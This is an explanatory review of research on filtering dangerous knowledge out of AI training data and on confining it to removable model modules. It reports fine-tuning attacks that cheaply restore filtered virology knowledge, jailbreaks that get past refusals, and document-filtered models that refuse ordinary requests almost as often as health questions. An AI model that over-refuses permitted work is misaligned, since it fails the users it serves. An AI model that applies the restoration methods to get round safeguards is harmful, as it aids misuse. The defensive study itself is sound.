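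To rank them, the researchers needed documents with known labels, and had none. They generated some by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer harmless science questions from MMLU, and having a version of it without refusal training answer WMDP questions. They then gave each method except the name search an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

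F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. In the example of a million documents, the blocklist alone scores 0.11 despite its excellent recall, and the two stages together score 0.66. F1 weights precision and recall equally, which may not match a developer's priorities. A developer who most wanted to avoid missing dangerous text could reasonably choose the blocklist alone.

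The large model with the first constitution did best, with an F1 of 0.96, and the fine-tuned small model scored 0.94. Running the large model over an entire pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues used the small one instead. They also tested two combinations. One added the name search and removed documents that either method flagged. The other was a two-step filter that ran the small model first and the large one second.

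They then trained models on the filtered data. Adding the name search made no consistent difference, which suggests that the small model was already finding most of the documents the search caught. The two-step filter failed, even though it contained the classifier with the highest F1. Models trained on its output did slightly better on the weapons-related questions than models trained on unfiltered data. If the large model was used to confirm what the small one had flagged, it must have wrongly cleared many documents.

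Chen and colleagues suggest that the synthetic test documents were too unlike real pretraining text. An answer to an exam question is short and about one thing, but a web page may mention a dangerous procedure in passing, or discuss a weapon at length without saying anything useful to an attacker. The researchers also think the line between harmful and harmless text may be too subtle to describe in instructions, and easier for a model to learn from labelled examples. The large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, may also have scored highly simply because it had written the test documents itself, which could have made them easier for it to classify.

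Chen and colleagues therefore filtered with the small model alone and tried several thresholds. A lower threshold removes more dangerous text but does more harm to useful knowledge, especially in chemistry and biology. They chose 0.939, at which filtering removed about a third of the model's above-chance performance on the weapons questions and caused no significant drop on tests of science, mathematics, code, prose and general knowledge. This threshold can't be compared with O'Brien and colleagues' 0.0105, because each classifier's scores have their own scale. Chen and colleagues seem to have picked the threshold using the same tests they report, which tends to make its results look a little better than they would on new questions.

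They also read samples of the text that the filter had flagged, and found that it was the kind they wanted to remove. This check suggests that the filter's precision was good, but it doesn't measure recall, since nobody read the documents that the filter had let through.

### How far the two experiments reach

In both studies, filtering reduced knowledge of a dangerous subject with little measured loss of other abilities. The effect looks larger in Deep Ignorance, but O'Brien and colleagues built their blocklist from the same collection of papers that the exam's questions drew on, so the filter closely matched the test. A developer worried about real weapons would lack such a collection, and would first have to decide which knowledge is dangerous and find examples of it. Chen and colleagues were closer to that position, because they worked from a general description of harmful content. The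 two studies also used different models and questions, so this may not explain the gap. Chen and colleagues don't report the size of their models or how much text the filter removed.

Both teams tested models that had limited knowledge even without filtering. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP's biology questions, to save compute for comparing filters. Neither team trained a model that could plan laboratory work, so the experiments show only that filtering can keep a modest model from learning specialist facts. A stronger model might infer some of the missing facts from the rest of biology, and these tests would not detect that.

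Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing bad behaviour. Other researchers had removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from the training data of small models, and found that the resulting chatbots were sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested two of these models, each with 1.7 billion weights. The filtered one was only slightly harder to fine-tune into answering harmful requests, and it was much more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of bad answers. They hypothesise that a model needs precise information to explain a laboratory technique, and that a filter can remove the small part of the corpus that contains it. Being abusive or agreeing to a harmful request, they suggest, takes no special knowledge, so a model can still do it after examples are removed from its training data.

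### Teaching the missing subject back

Chen and colleagues left fine-tuning attacks to later work. O'Brien and colleagues ran their 10,000-step attack with the WMDP papers four times on each model, twice adjusting all the weights and twice adjusting only a small set of added weights.

Fine-tuning raised every model's score on WMDP, but the filtered models still did noticeably worse than the unfiltered one. The paper shows the recovery only as curves, so the size of the remaining gap is hard to state exactly. O'Brien and colleagues count a model as tamper-resistant if it stays below the unfiltered baseline, a modest standard that a model could meet even after recovering most of the lost knowledge. Filtering looks more impressive when compared with other safeguards. Circuit breaking, a method applied after training that disrupts a model's internal processing of a subject, lost its effect after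 a small amount of the same fine-tuning. They estimate that filtering withstood more than ten times as much.

The two methods differed even more clearly after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which contained no specialist biology. This training left the filtered models' scores unchanged but quickly undid circuit breaking. A model with suppressed knowledge can recover it during unrelated training, even if the person training it has no interest in weapons. The filtered models had little knowledge to recover, so they would have to be trained on the subject itself.

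The amount of knowledge that fine-tuning restored depended on the training material. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on 80,000 of the documents that the filter had removed, choosing those with the highest classifier scores. The same number of tokens from the WMDP papers restored more knowledge, especially on the fill-in test. An attacker with roughly relevant text would therefore make slower progress than one with a specialist collection, although the gap would probably shrink if the first attacker had everything the filter had removed.

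Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone who already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model could reverse the Deep Ignorance filter for less than $100. Their own experiments used protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins much as chatbots learn from text. Filtering viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, but fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for about $80 at most. Those sequences come from a public database, so an attacker wouldn't need experts to assemble them.

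Later work has also weakened the claim that filtering itself makes a model slow to relearn. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) ran short fine-tuning attacks on the published Deep Ignorance models and found that the filtered model's advantage could disappear or even reverse, depending on the details of the attack. Filtering is also no longer the most resistant method, since *DETER* (2026) describes a way to suppress knowledge during pretraining that takes substantially more fine-tuning to undo.

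Deep Ignorance's lead author, O'Brien (2026), has since become more cautious about the study's message. In an autumn 2026 post, O'Brien worried that the paper had painted "a too rosy picture of data filtering" and that companies were treating the method as a robust solution. O'Brien still thinks filtering prevents a model from learning a subject, but calls it insufficient on its own for open-weight models, because an attacker can fine-tune the model on the missing material or supply it in the prompt.

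## Does filtering still work as models grow?

O'Brien and colleagues trained only models with 6.9 billion weights, so their experiments can't show whether filtering becomes more or less effective as models grow. There are good reasons to expect either.

Larger models learn more from each example, so a few hundred dangerous documents that slip past a filter might teach a large model a great deal, even if a small model would learn nothing from them. In an early example, OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 learned basic French from short passages that happened to appear in some of its English training documents. A larger model may also work out missing facts from related subjects that the developer left in the training data.

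Filtering could instead become more effective as models grow. Roland and colleagues suspect that a small model improves on any subject mostly by learning how language works in general, which it can do from any text. Removing virology text from its training data would then make little difference, because it would hardly have learned any virology. A large model would have learned a lot, so it would lose more. In their experiments, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion weights.

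Both effects could operate at once, and only experiments on models of several sizes can show which is larger. The most detailed experiments of this kind on language models are in Rathi and Radford (2026), *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They trained series of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and tried to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping biology. Medicine stood in for dangerous knowledge, since models this small have no dangerous abilities to measure. They counted symptoms, treatments, human physiology, virology and disease as medicine, but not psychology or public health. The models trained on educational web pages, with proportionally more text for the larger models.

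### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Rathi and Radford's main filter works on individual tokens, whereas the filters in the previous section kept or discarded whole documents. Medical facts are scattered so widely that a document filter can't catch them all without discarding most of the corpus. About 23% of the documents in their corpus contained no medical tokens, while 37% were more than a tenth medical. The remaining 40% or so contained a little medicine, like a web page about a hydroponic farm that mentions salmonella in passing. The document filter they built for comparison flagged 18% of the documents, and only half the tokens in those were medical.

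The experiments used two ways of filtering tokens. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens, but its errors in predicting them don't change the weights. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. In the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter before lunch", loss masking lets the model read every word but doesn't train it to predict "inserted the catheter". Removal replaces those three words with placeholders. Loss masking keeps sentences coherent, but a model may still learn something about catheters when it uses the word to predict other words. Removal prevents that but leaves gaps in the text.

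No large body of text has every token labelled as medical or not, so Rathi and Radford generated their own labels. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. They used other language models to describe the features and pick out the 600 medical ones. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered phrases as well as keywords. This was too slow for a whole corpus, so they trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens. The classifier uses the words on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security.

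To compare the two kinds of filter, Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million weights at a range of thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When both filters made the models worse at predicting medical text by the same amount, token filtering harmed their prediction of biology papers less than the other kind did.

### What the larger models lost

Rathi and Radford measured the effect of scale by converting loss into computation, much as Roland and colleagues do with the compute ratio:

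compute slowdown = (computation used to train the filtered model) / (computation an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss)

On medical text, the slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filter. At 1.8 billion weights, it was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for token removal.

These ratios can be converted to model sizes. In this experiment, a model with twice the weights also trained on twice the text, so computation grew with the square of the number of weights. A 30-fold slowdown therefore means the document-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million weights. For token removal, the equivalent unfiltered model has about 22 million weights. This is smaller than any model in the series, so the 7,000-fold figure seems to depend on extending a trend line beyond the data. The test also magnified the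 difference because Rathi and Radford had stripped non-medical tokens out of the medical test papers, so the loss mostly reflects specialist vocabulary.

Loss is also biased towards token filtering, because the method withholds practice at predicting exactly these tokens. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested the largest models with exams and open-ended questions. They first fine-tuned the models on 122,000 multiple-choice questions to teach them the format. All the filtered models scored around chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and hardly changed scores in other subjects.

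The difference between the filters was clearer on open-ended questions about health. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers, and the token-filtered models were correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. When asked how adults get botulism, a form of food poisoning, the model trained with loss masking attributed it to bullying and social media. The document-filtered model correctly linked botulism to food but named the wrong bacteria.

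The evidence that filtering improves with scale comes only from loss, because Rathi and Radford ran the exams only at 1.8 billion weights. Smaller models did too badly on them even without filtering. The filtered models still got better at predicting medical text as they grew, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones, so the gap between them widened. A developer who wants to keep a model below a fixed level of dangerous knowledge would need to know the filtered model's own level, which the gap doesn't measure.

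A developer who wants these benefits has to filter from the start. In models of up to 521 million weights, filtering was about ten times less effective when it began 40% of the way through training than when it was used throughout.

### Teaching medicine back

Rathi and Radford then attacked their filtered models by fine-tuning them on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model's loss. For comparison, they also attacked an unfiltered model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. At 1.8 billion weights, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, while undoing loss masking took 3 times as many and undoing token removal took 13 times as many. The RMU model started out far worse at medical text than any of the filtered models, but most of that deficit disappeared within a couple of fine-tuning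 steps.

Filtering's advantage over RMU grew with model size, but so did the attacker's advantage over the developer. For every method, attackers needed less fine-tuning, as a share of pretraining compute, on larger models. The margin for document filtering was also much smaller than the tenfold margin O'Brien and colleagues estimated, though they compared filtering with a different post-training method and used a different test.

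### Mislabelled tokens

Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. To test how much such errors matter, they flipped some of its labels at random and trained new models on the resulting data. A small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, and further increases had progressively smaller effects. Filtering achieved the 7,000-fold slowdown with imperfect labels, but it probably needed them to be fairly accurate.

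A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold and removing far more text. This removes most of the medical material and a good deal of harmless material, but a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what is left. Rathi and Radford found that this worked better as models grew, though at any given size, more aggressive filters made the models worse at everything. Scale clearly helps filtering in this way, provided that the developer can afford the extra training.

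In another respect, scale makes labelling harder. Rathi and Radford took their labels from models far more capable than the ones they were training, but a company training the most capable model in existence has no stronger model to label its data. To imitate this situation, Rathi and Radford had a classifier with only 13 million weights label text for a larger one to learn from. The larger token classifier performed better than the small one that labelled its data, but the larger document classifier performed worse. Labels for whole sentences or documents were also nearly as good for training the token classifier as labels for single tokens. These results are encouraging for medicine, which even a weak model can recognise by its vocabulary, but a weak labeller might do much worse with text that only an expert would see as dangerous.

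### Does a model need to know a danger to refuse it?

A common objection to filtering is that a model can't recognise, and so can't refuse, a danger it has never learned about. On this view, a developer should instead teach the model the dangerous material and then how to respond to it.

Studies of toxic language support the objection. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* reports that removing toxic text from two large training corpora led to models that produced less toxic text but were also worse at identifying it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead trained models with about a billion weights on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts, up to a quarter of the total. Models trained on more 4chan text were better at recognising toxicity, but their raw output was also more toxic.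 When the researchers adjusted the models' internal activity to steer them away from toxicity, however, models trained on some 4chan text became less toxic than the model trained on none. Their explanation is that a model stores a rare concept mixed up with unrelated ones, so suppressing it damages other things, while a more common concept is easier to isolate.

Rathi and Radford expected the same problem with medicine but mostly didn't find it. They fine-tuned their largest chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tested them on new examples of both. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. Document filtering, the method developers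 have mostly studied, made refusal harder to teach, and the model trained with it refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

Rathi and Radford think that a token-filtered model learns to refuse whatever is unfamiliar. Medical terms are unfamiliar to it, so they are easy to pick out. Toxic language uses words familiar to every model, and recognising it requires judging how they are used. As evidence, they found that a simple classifier applied to the models' internal activity could separate medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in filtered models as in an unfiltered one. In models with 61 million weights, though, such a classifier had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease.

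If this is right, a filtered model can learn to refuse all questions about a missing subject, but not to refuse only some of them. For example, a developer who had removed all of virology couldn't then train the model to discuss vaccines but decline questions about making a virus more transmissible. Refusal is still worth teaching to a filtered model, because declining a question is better than giving a false answer, such as that bullying causes botulism.

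### Models trained on proteins and genomes

Filtering matters even more for AI models that learn from biological sequences. Developers often release these models' weights openly, and their usual safeguard is to leave dangerous sequences out of the training data. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded sequences unique to viruses and any from an official list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Evo 2, a genome model, learned from about 9 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms, including humans, whose cells have a nucleus. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, this weakened the model's predictions about human viruses.

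Maiwald and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, ran the only one of these biological studies that varied model size. They used the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models, and trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on equal amounts of data. In one test, the models ranked mutations by how much they would impair a protein, and the researchers compared these rankings with laboratory measurements. A rank correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean none. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 in unfiltered models but by only 0.071, about a third as much, in models trained without viral proteins. For other proteins, filtered and unfiltered models both improved by about 0.23. Loss and a test of protein structure showed the same pattern, so filtering impaired larger models more on viral proteins.

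Most of the average loss in performance came from one virus family, the retroviruses, which include HIV. In the mutation test at 3 billion weights, it was the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that filtering had an effect, and results for the influenza family hardly changed. The unfiltered models predicted retrovirus sequences best, so performance there had the most room to fall. Each model size had only one training run.

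Removing a broader set of sequences helped, but with diminishing returns. The broader set included viruses that don't infect humans and non-viral relatives of viral proteins. At 650 million weights, excluding these 42 times as many entries increased the damage to viral prediction by a factor of only about 1.6.

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences until they matched the unfiltered ones. The table shows what this required for language modelling, the most expensive ability to restore. The paper gives the dollar figures for the largest model, and the figures for the other two are calculated at the same rate.

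| Weights | Operations needed (billion billion) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 | $47 to $79 |

Undoing the filter costs more in larger models because filtering opens a wider gap in them and each step of fine-tuning costs more. The larger models learned faster per step, but not enough to offset this. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. But if it kept rising roughly in proportion to size, undoing the filter in a model a hundred times larger than their largest would still cost only thousands of dollars.

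They also report that larger models needed a growing share of their pretraining tokens to recover, whereas Rathi and Radford found a shrinking share. The two results may conflict less than they seem, because Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of pretraining text, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more, so a constant amount of fine-tuning would be a shrinking share of it. Maiwald and colleagues' evidence for a growing share is also weaker for the largest models. A training step takes about four times as much compute at 3 billion weights as at 650 million, and that alone could account for the difference between those two models in the table.

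Two earlier studies attacked Evo 2 itself. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the version with 7 billion weights on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans, and kept 12 more for testing. They measured perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next letter. DNA has four letters, so a model that guesses evenly has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect one has a perplexity of 1. Before fine-tuning, Evo 2's median perplexity on the training viruses was 3.84, barely better than guessing. Afterwards it was 2.16 on those viruses, but 3.55 on the 12 test viruses. A control model, fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria, reached 3.73 on the same 12, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

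Black and colleagues also tested whether the models could tell which mutations help the virus that causes COVID-19 escape the immune system. None of the models had seen that virus. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the fine-tuned model scored 0.59, the original model did no better than guessing, and a specialised tool scored 0.8. Fine-tuning therefore restored some ability that extended to a virus the model had not seen, but much less than an attacker could get from existing software. The researchers had to shorten the stretch of DNA that Evo 2 reads at once from a million letters to about 4,000, which may have reduced its performance.

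Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that recovery depended on how closely related the viruses were. After less than an hour of fine-tuning on other species in the same genus, using one high-end chip, Evo 2 predicted an unseen species as well as it predicted harmless DNA. Generalizing to a different genus was much harder, and for one group of herpesviruses, 2,000 steps of fine-tuning brought no significant improvement. They also trained simple readouts on the filtered model's internal activity, without fine-tuning the model itself. These readouts predicted the effects of viral mutations about as well as a model trained without filtering, so Evo 2's poor scores had understated what it had learned from the rest of biology.

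Both teams used only the 7-billion-weight version of Evo 2, although versions with 1 billion and 40 billion exist, so their work doesn't show whether scale helps filtering in genome models. Scale is also unlikely to help against an attacker who can download the missing sequences. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes filtering in open biological models as a way to slow or deter misuse rather than block it, and warns that language models can help people remove such safeguards.

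### How far the trend has been tested

A recent result might seem to count against filtering the training data of large models. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared models trained on samples of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, with models trained on versions cleaned by standard quality filters. Small models did better on the cleaned text, but models with at least 330 million weights did better on the unfiltered text if they trained for long enough. Mohri and colleagues project that for an archive of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text could become the better choice at around 10<sup>30</sup> training operations.

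These filters removed repetitive, non-English or otherwise low-quality pages, and the researchers measured how well the models predicted general and educational text. They didn't test whether filtering can keep a model from learning a particular subject. If anything, their finding that large models benefit from almost any text fits the idea that a large model loses more than a small one when text is left out. The filters also discarded between half and 98% of the data, whereas a filter for dangerous material might discard a few percent.

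Less reassuringly, large models in one of their experiments benefited even from extra documents whose words the researchers had shuffled into random order. Shuffling a sentence about the capital of France still leaves "France" and "Paris" close together, and a large enough model can make use of that. If a filter missed garbled or fragmentary text about weapons, such a model might likewise learn from it.

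Rathi and Radford raise a similar worry about their own results. They suggest that filtering could become more effective up to some model size and less effective beyond it, once models can learn a dangerous ability from the few samples that slip through, or from a few examples in a prompt. A trend measured on small models would not reveal this turning point. Even then, they expect filtering to help a company that runs its own model. A model that has to work out the missing knowledge in writing gives the company's monitoring software more to catch, but nobody monitors an open-weight model in that way.

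The experiments that varied model size used much smaller models than the ones companies deploy. Rathi and Radford's largest language model had 1.8 billion weights, and Roland and colleagues' largest had 5 billion. Leading companies rarely publish the size of their models, but a model with a trillion weights would be about 550 times as large as Rathi and Radford's largest. Training it by the same recipe would take roughly 300,000 times as much computation. Between Rathi and Radford's smallest and largest models, training computation increased less than a thousandfold.

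## Can dangerous knowledge be confined to a removable part of the model?

Filtering produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. A vaccine laboratory needs a model that knows virology well, but the model's developer may not want to offer it to the public. To serve both with filtering alone, the developer would have to train two models from scratch, plus another for each further combination of subjects that a group of users needs. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the cost of this approach prohibitive for leading models.

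A cheaper option is to train one model and vary what it will discuss with each user. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposed sorting sensitive topics into categories that users unlock by proving who they are. An identity check might be enough for gene-editing protocols, while material on the surface proteins of viruses would require a biosafety certificate. The model would refuse everyone else, but a jailbreak can get past a refusal. If the model's knowledge of virology were in one known part of the network, the developer could instead remove that part from the public version.

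### Gradient routing

A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, showing how the model's prediction error would change if that weight increased slightly. After each batch of text, the training algorithm moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error.

In ordinary training, any text can change any weight, so a model's virology ends up mixed with the rest of its knowledge. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to control this. They multiply gradients by a mask that depends on the text. In its simplest form:

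change in a weight = − learning rate × mask × gradient

During training, a mask can control which of a model's weights a text changes. The text changes weights with a mask value of 1 as usual and has no effect on those with a value of 0. A developer could let virology text change only a small group of neurons, then delete those neurons after training.

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a model with 28 million weights that writes children's stories. They wanted to remove what it learned from the roughly one-fifth of stories that mention forests, trees or woodlands. They added neurons to some layers, routed selected words from those stories to the new neurons, deleted these neurons after training, and briefly fine-tuned the model on other stories to repair the damage. When they labelled only some of the forest stories, this method removed more of what the model had learned from forest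 stories than filtering out the labelled ones did. It also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text they routed.

They then tried virology in a model with 700 million weights, routing 20 tokens, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting the neurons initially harmed the model's predictions of ordinary web text more than its predictions of virology papers. After 32 steps of repair on web text and a small fine-tuning attack, the model's loss was 0.18 above its original level on virology but only 0.03 above it on web text. The attack used only two examples, so the result is little guide to what a serious attacker could recover. The increase on virology was almost as large, at 0.17, when the researchers left the 20 routed tokens out of the measurement. The deleted neurons had therefore learned about virology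 beyond the chosen words.

### Selective Gradient Masking

In December 2025, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, published an improved version called Selective Gradient Masking. Language models alternate between attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and blocks of neurons that process it. Shilov and colleagues reserve a few of both in every layer for the subject they want to remove. In their largest model they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons per layer. Training then depends on the label of the text:

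- When text is labelled as belonging to the forget domain, the whole network makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights change.
- When text is confidently labelled as something else, the reserved weights are switched off and the others learn to manage without them.
- The remaining text, which is most of the corpus, trains the whole network in the ordinary way.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

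Cloud and colleagues masked the error signals as they passed backwards through a few layers. This disturbed the gradients of other weights and still let some text from the forget domain change weights it shouldn't have. Shilov and colleagues instead compute all the gradients normally, then set the unwanted ones to zero.

The first test aimed to remove Spanish from a model with 64 million weights, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. The researchers left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled to imitate a classifier that misses some Spanish text. With a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without masking. After removal, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled material had leaked into the rest of the network. A filter that missed the same stories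 would have let all 144 million tokens through. Leakage fell as model size rose from 8 million to 64 million weights.

This made the model worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, its English was about as good as that of a filtered model 80% of the way through training. Spanish is also much easier to separate from English than dangerous biology is from ordinary biology, because the two languages share few words.

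The second test was more realistic. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. They used Wikipedia's automatic classifier to give each article one topic, so biology in an article about medicine went unlabelled. They compared masking with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much each method effectively reduced the model's training computation on each subject. A figure of 95% means that an unfiltered model would reach the same loss with 5% of the computation.

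| Computation lost | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models improved on general topics because the freed training time went to additional general articles. Masking removed the most biology. It damaged knowledge of neighbouring subjects less than the strict filter did, but much more than the weak one did. A reduction of 99% instead of 95% means that the model kept the equivalent of 1% of the computation instead of 5%, or one-fifth as much. The 1% figure is uncertain because it lies just below the range of training runs that Shilov and colleagues used for the conversion.

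The researchers then fine-tuned the models on a mixture of biology and other articles until they predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model. This took 350 steps after masking and 50 after the unlearning method RMU. Masking therefore did more than suppress the knowledge, but it had no advantage over filtering, since the strictly filtered model also took 350 steps and the weakly filtered one took 325. The 350 steps used about 92 million tokens of biology, roughly two-thirds of the amount in the original corpus.

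In principle, one training run now gives the developer two models, one with the reserved weights and one without. To serve trusted users, the method has to both teach the dangerous subject well and remove it cleanly. But the version that kept its reserved weights had an 85% loss of computation on biology, so it would have been little use to a biologist. When Shilov and colleagues reserved more neurons and relaxed the masking, the loss fell to 30% with the reserved weights in place and was 88% after they were deleted.

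### GRAM's removable modules

Roland and colleagues designed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) to confine dangerous knowledge to a removable part of the model. They published the method in July 2026. Most of them work at the company AE Studio, and they developed GRAM with Anthropic, which has not used it in any production model.

GRAM leaves the attention heads alone and adds small modules beside the block of neurons in every layer, one module for each sensitive subject. The original block, called the core, is always on. The layer's output is the sum of whatever is switched on:

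*h*<sub>out</sub> = *m*<sub>1</sub>*E*<sub>1</sub>(*h*<sub>in</sub>) + *m*<sub>2</sub>*E*<sub>2</sub>(*h*<sub>in</sub>) + … + *m*<sub>N</sub>*E*<sub>N</sub>(*h*<sub>in</sub>)

Here *h*<sub>in</sub> is the list of numbers entering the layer's neurons, *E*<sub>1</sub> is the core, and *E*<sub>2</sub> to *E*<sub>N</sub> are the modules. Each *m* is a switch set to 0 or 1, and *m*<sub>1</sub> is always 1. If the modules are virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, in that order, the vaccine laboratory's version would have its switches set to 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, and the public version would have them set to 1, 0, 0, 0, 0.

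When the model trains on a batch of virology text, the virology module and the core (here meaning everything outside the modules, including the attention heads) make the prediction together. The module always learns from the result, but the core learns from it only some of the time, which was half the time in the main experiment.

One reason to let the core learn from virology papers is that they also teach a model about scientific writing and reasoning. Roland and colleagues measured the trade-off between general ability and removal in a small model trained on children's stories. When the core never learned from the sensitive topics, its compute ratio was 0.90 on general stories and 0.69 on the removed topics. When it always learned from them, the ratios rose to 0.97 and 0.89, so the core was better overall but removal was much weaker.

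Batches of general text always train the core. In the main experiment, one randomly chosen module is also switched on and trained for a fifth of these batches. Without this step, the modules would never be trained on ordinary text and would interfere with the model's performance on it when switched on. In the story model without this step, the core's compute ratio on general stories was 0.98 with all modules off but 0.87 with one on. Switching on a module for some general batches removed the difference. When a module was on for every general batch, however, the core came to depend on the modules and did badly without them.

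### Four subjects in one model

The main experiment used a model with 800 million weights, trained on about 16 billion tokens of general web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of the four sensitive subjects. Each module had 49 million weights.

Roland and colleagues tested five versions of the model, one with every module off and four with a single module on. They compared these with five models trained separately on filtered data. GRAM roughly matched the filtered models on general text, on the subjects each version was meant to keep and on those it was meant to lack. It also resisted a short fine-tuning attack about as well. By contrast, the same attack reversed most of the effect of MaxEnt, an unlearning method that had looked effective beforehand. Because all five GRAM versions came from one training run, they took a fifth of the computation that filtering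 did.

Roland and colleagues gave the story model an opening in which a boy called Samuel hears a strange whirring outside his home. He finds a small glowing alien when the module for alien encounters is on, and sees tiny robots working in the fields when it is off. The story still makes sense with the module off, but the model is no longer likely to explain the noise with a spaceship. In the 800-million-weight model, the switch can also be set to values between 0 and 1, which restores a subject gradually without affecting general performance.

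Four modules that can each be on or off give 16 possible versions of the model, and filtering would need a separate training run for each. Roland and colleagues tested only one version with more than one module on, the version with all four. It predicted virology as well as the version with only the virology module on, although the model had never trained with all four on at once. This result is encouraging for the other ten combinations, which remain untested. In the small story model, the separation also held with as many as 20 modules, although removal became slightly weaker.

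The same team trained GRAM models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and tested only the version that keeps virology and lacks the other three subjects. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, so its gap from an ordinary model also widened with size. But Roland and colleagues point out that the larger models were still better than the smaller ones at the subjects they were meant to lack.

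There is the least evidence for the largest models, with only one run each at 2 billion and 5 billion weights. The 5-billion-weight GRAM model was also unexpectedly good at virology. In the smaller runs, the team had combined gradients in a way that weakened the modules' learning, and had compensated by showing the model three or four times as much of the sensitive text. For the largest model, they corrected the method but kept the extra text. The largest run was therefore trained differently from the others, though this doesn't cast doubt on the removal.

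### Why unlabelled text settles in the module

All these GRAM results rely on every text having a correct label. Roland and colleagues dropped that requirement by withholding the labels from half the training data of a model with 400 million weights. For filtering, they treated unlabelled text as general text, so half of the sensitive material stayed in the corpus. For GRAM, they switched on every module when training on unlabelled text and updated the whole network.

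With all four modules deleted, GRAM's average compute ratio on the sensitive subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering (lower means better removal). GRAM did slightly worse on general text, at 0.96 against 0.99. To get this result, Roland and colleagues had to shrink each module from 10% to 1.25% of the usual size of the core block.

The proposed explanation is absorption, an idea from Cloud and colleagues. Suppose the virology module has already learned a good deal about influenza from labelled papers, and the model is then trained on an unlabelled web page about the subject. The module is on and helps predict the specialist words, so the prediction error is small. A small error produces a small gradient, so the core learns little of the same material. Any further learning tends to improve the features already in use, which are in the module.

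In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed a single token, "California", to one of the many numbers that a language model passes between its layers. After training, that number represented a broader idea than California. The tokens most closely tied to it included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, none of which they had routed.

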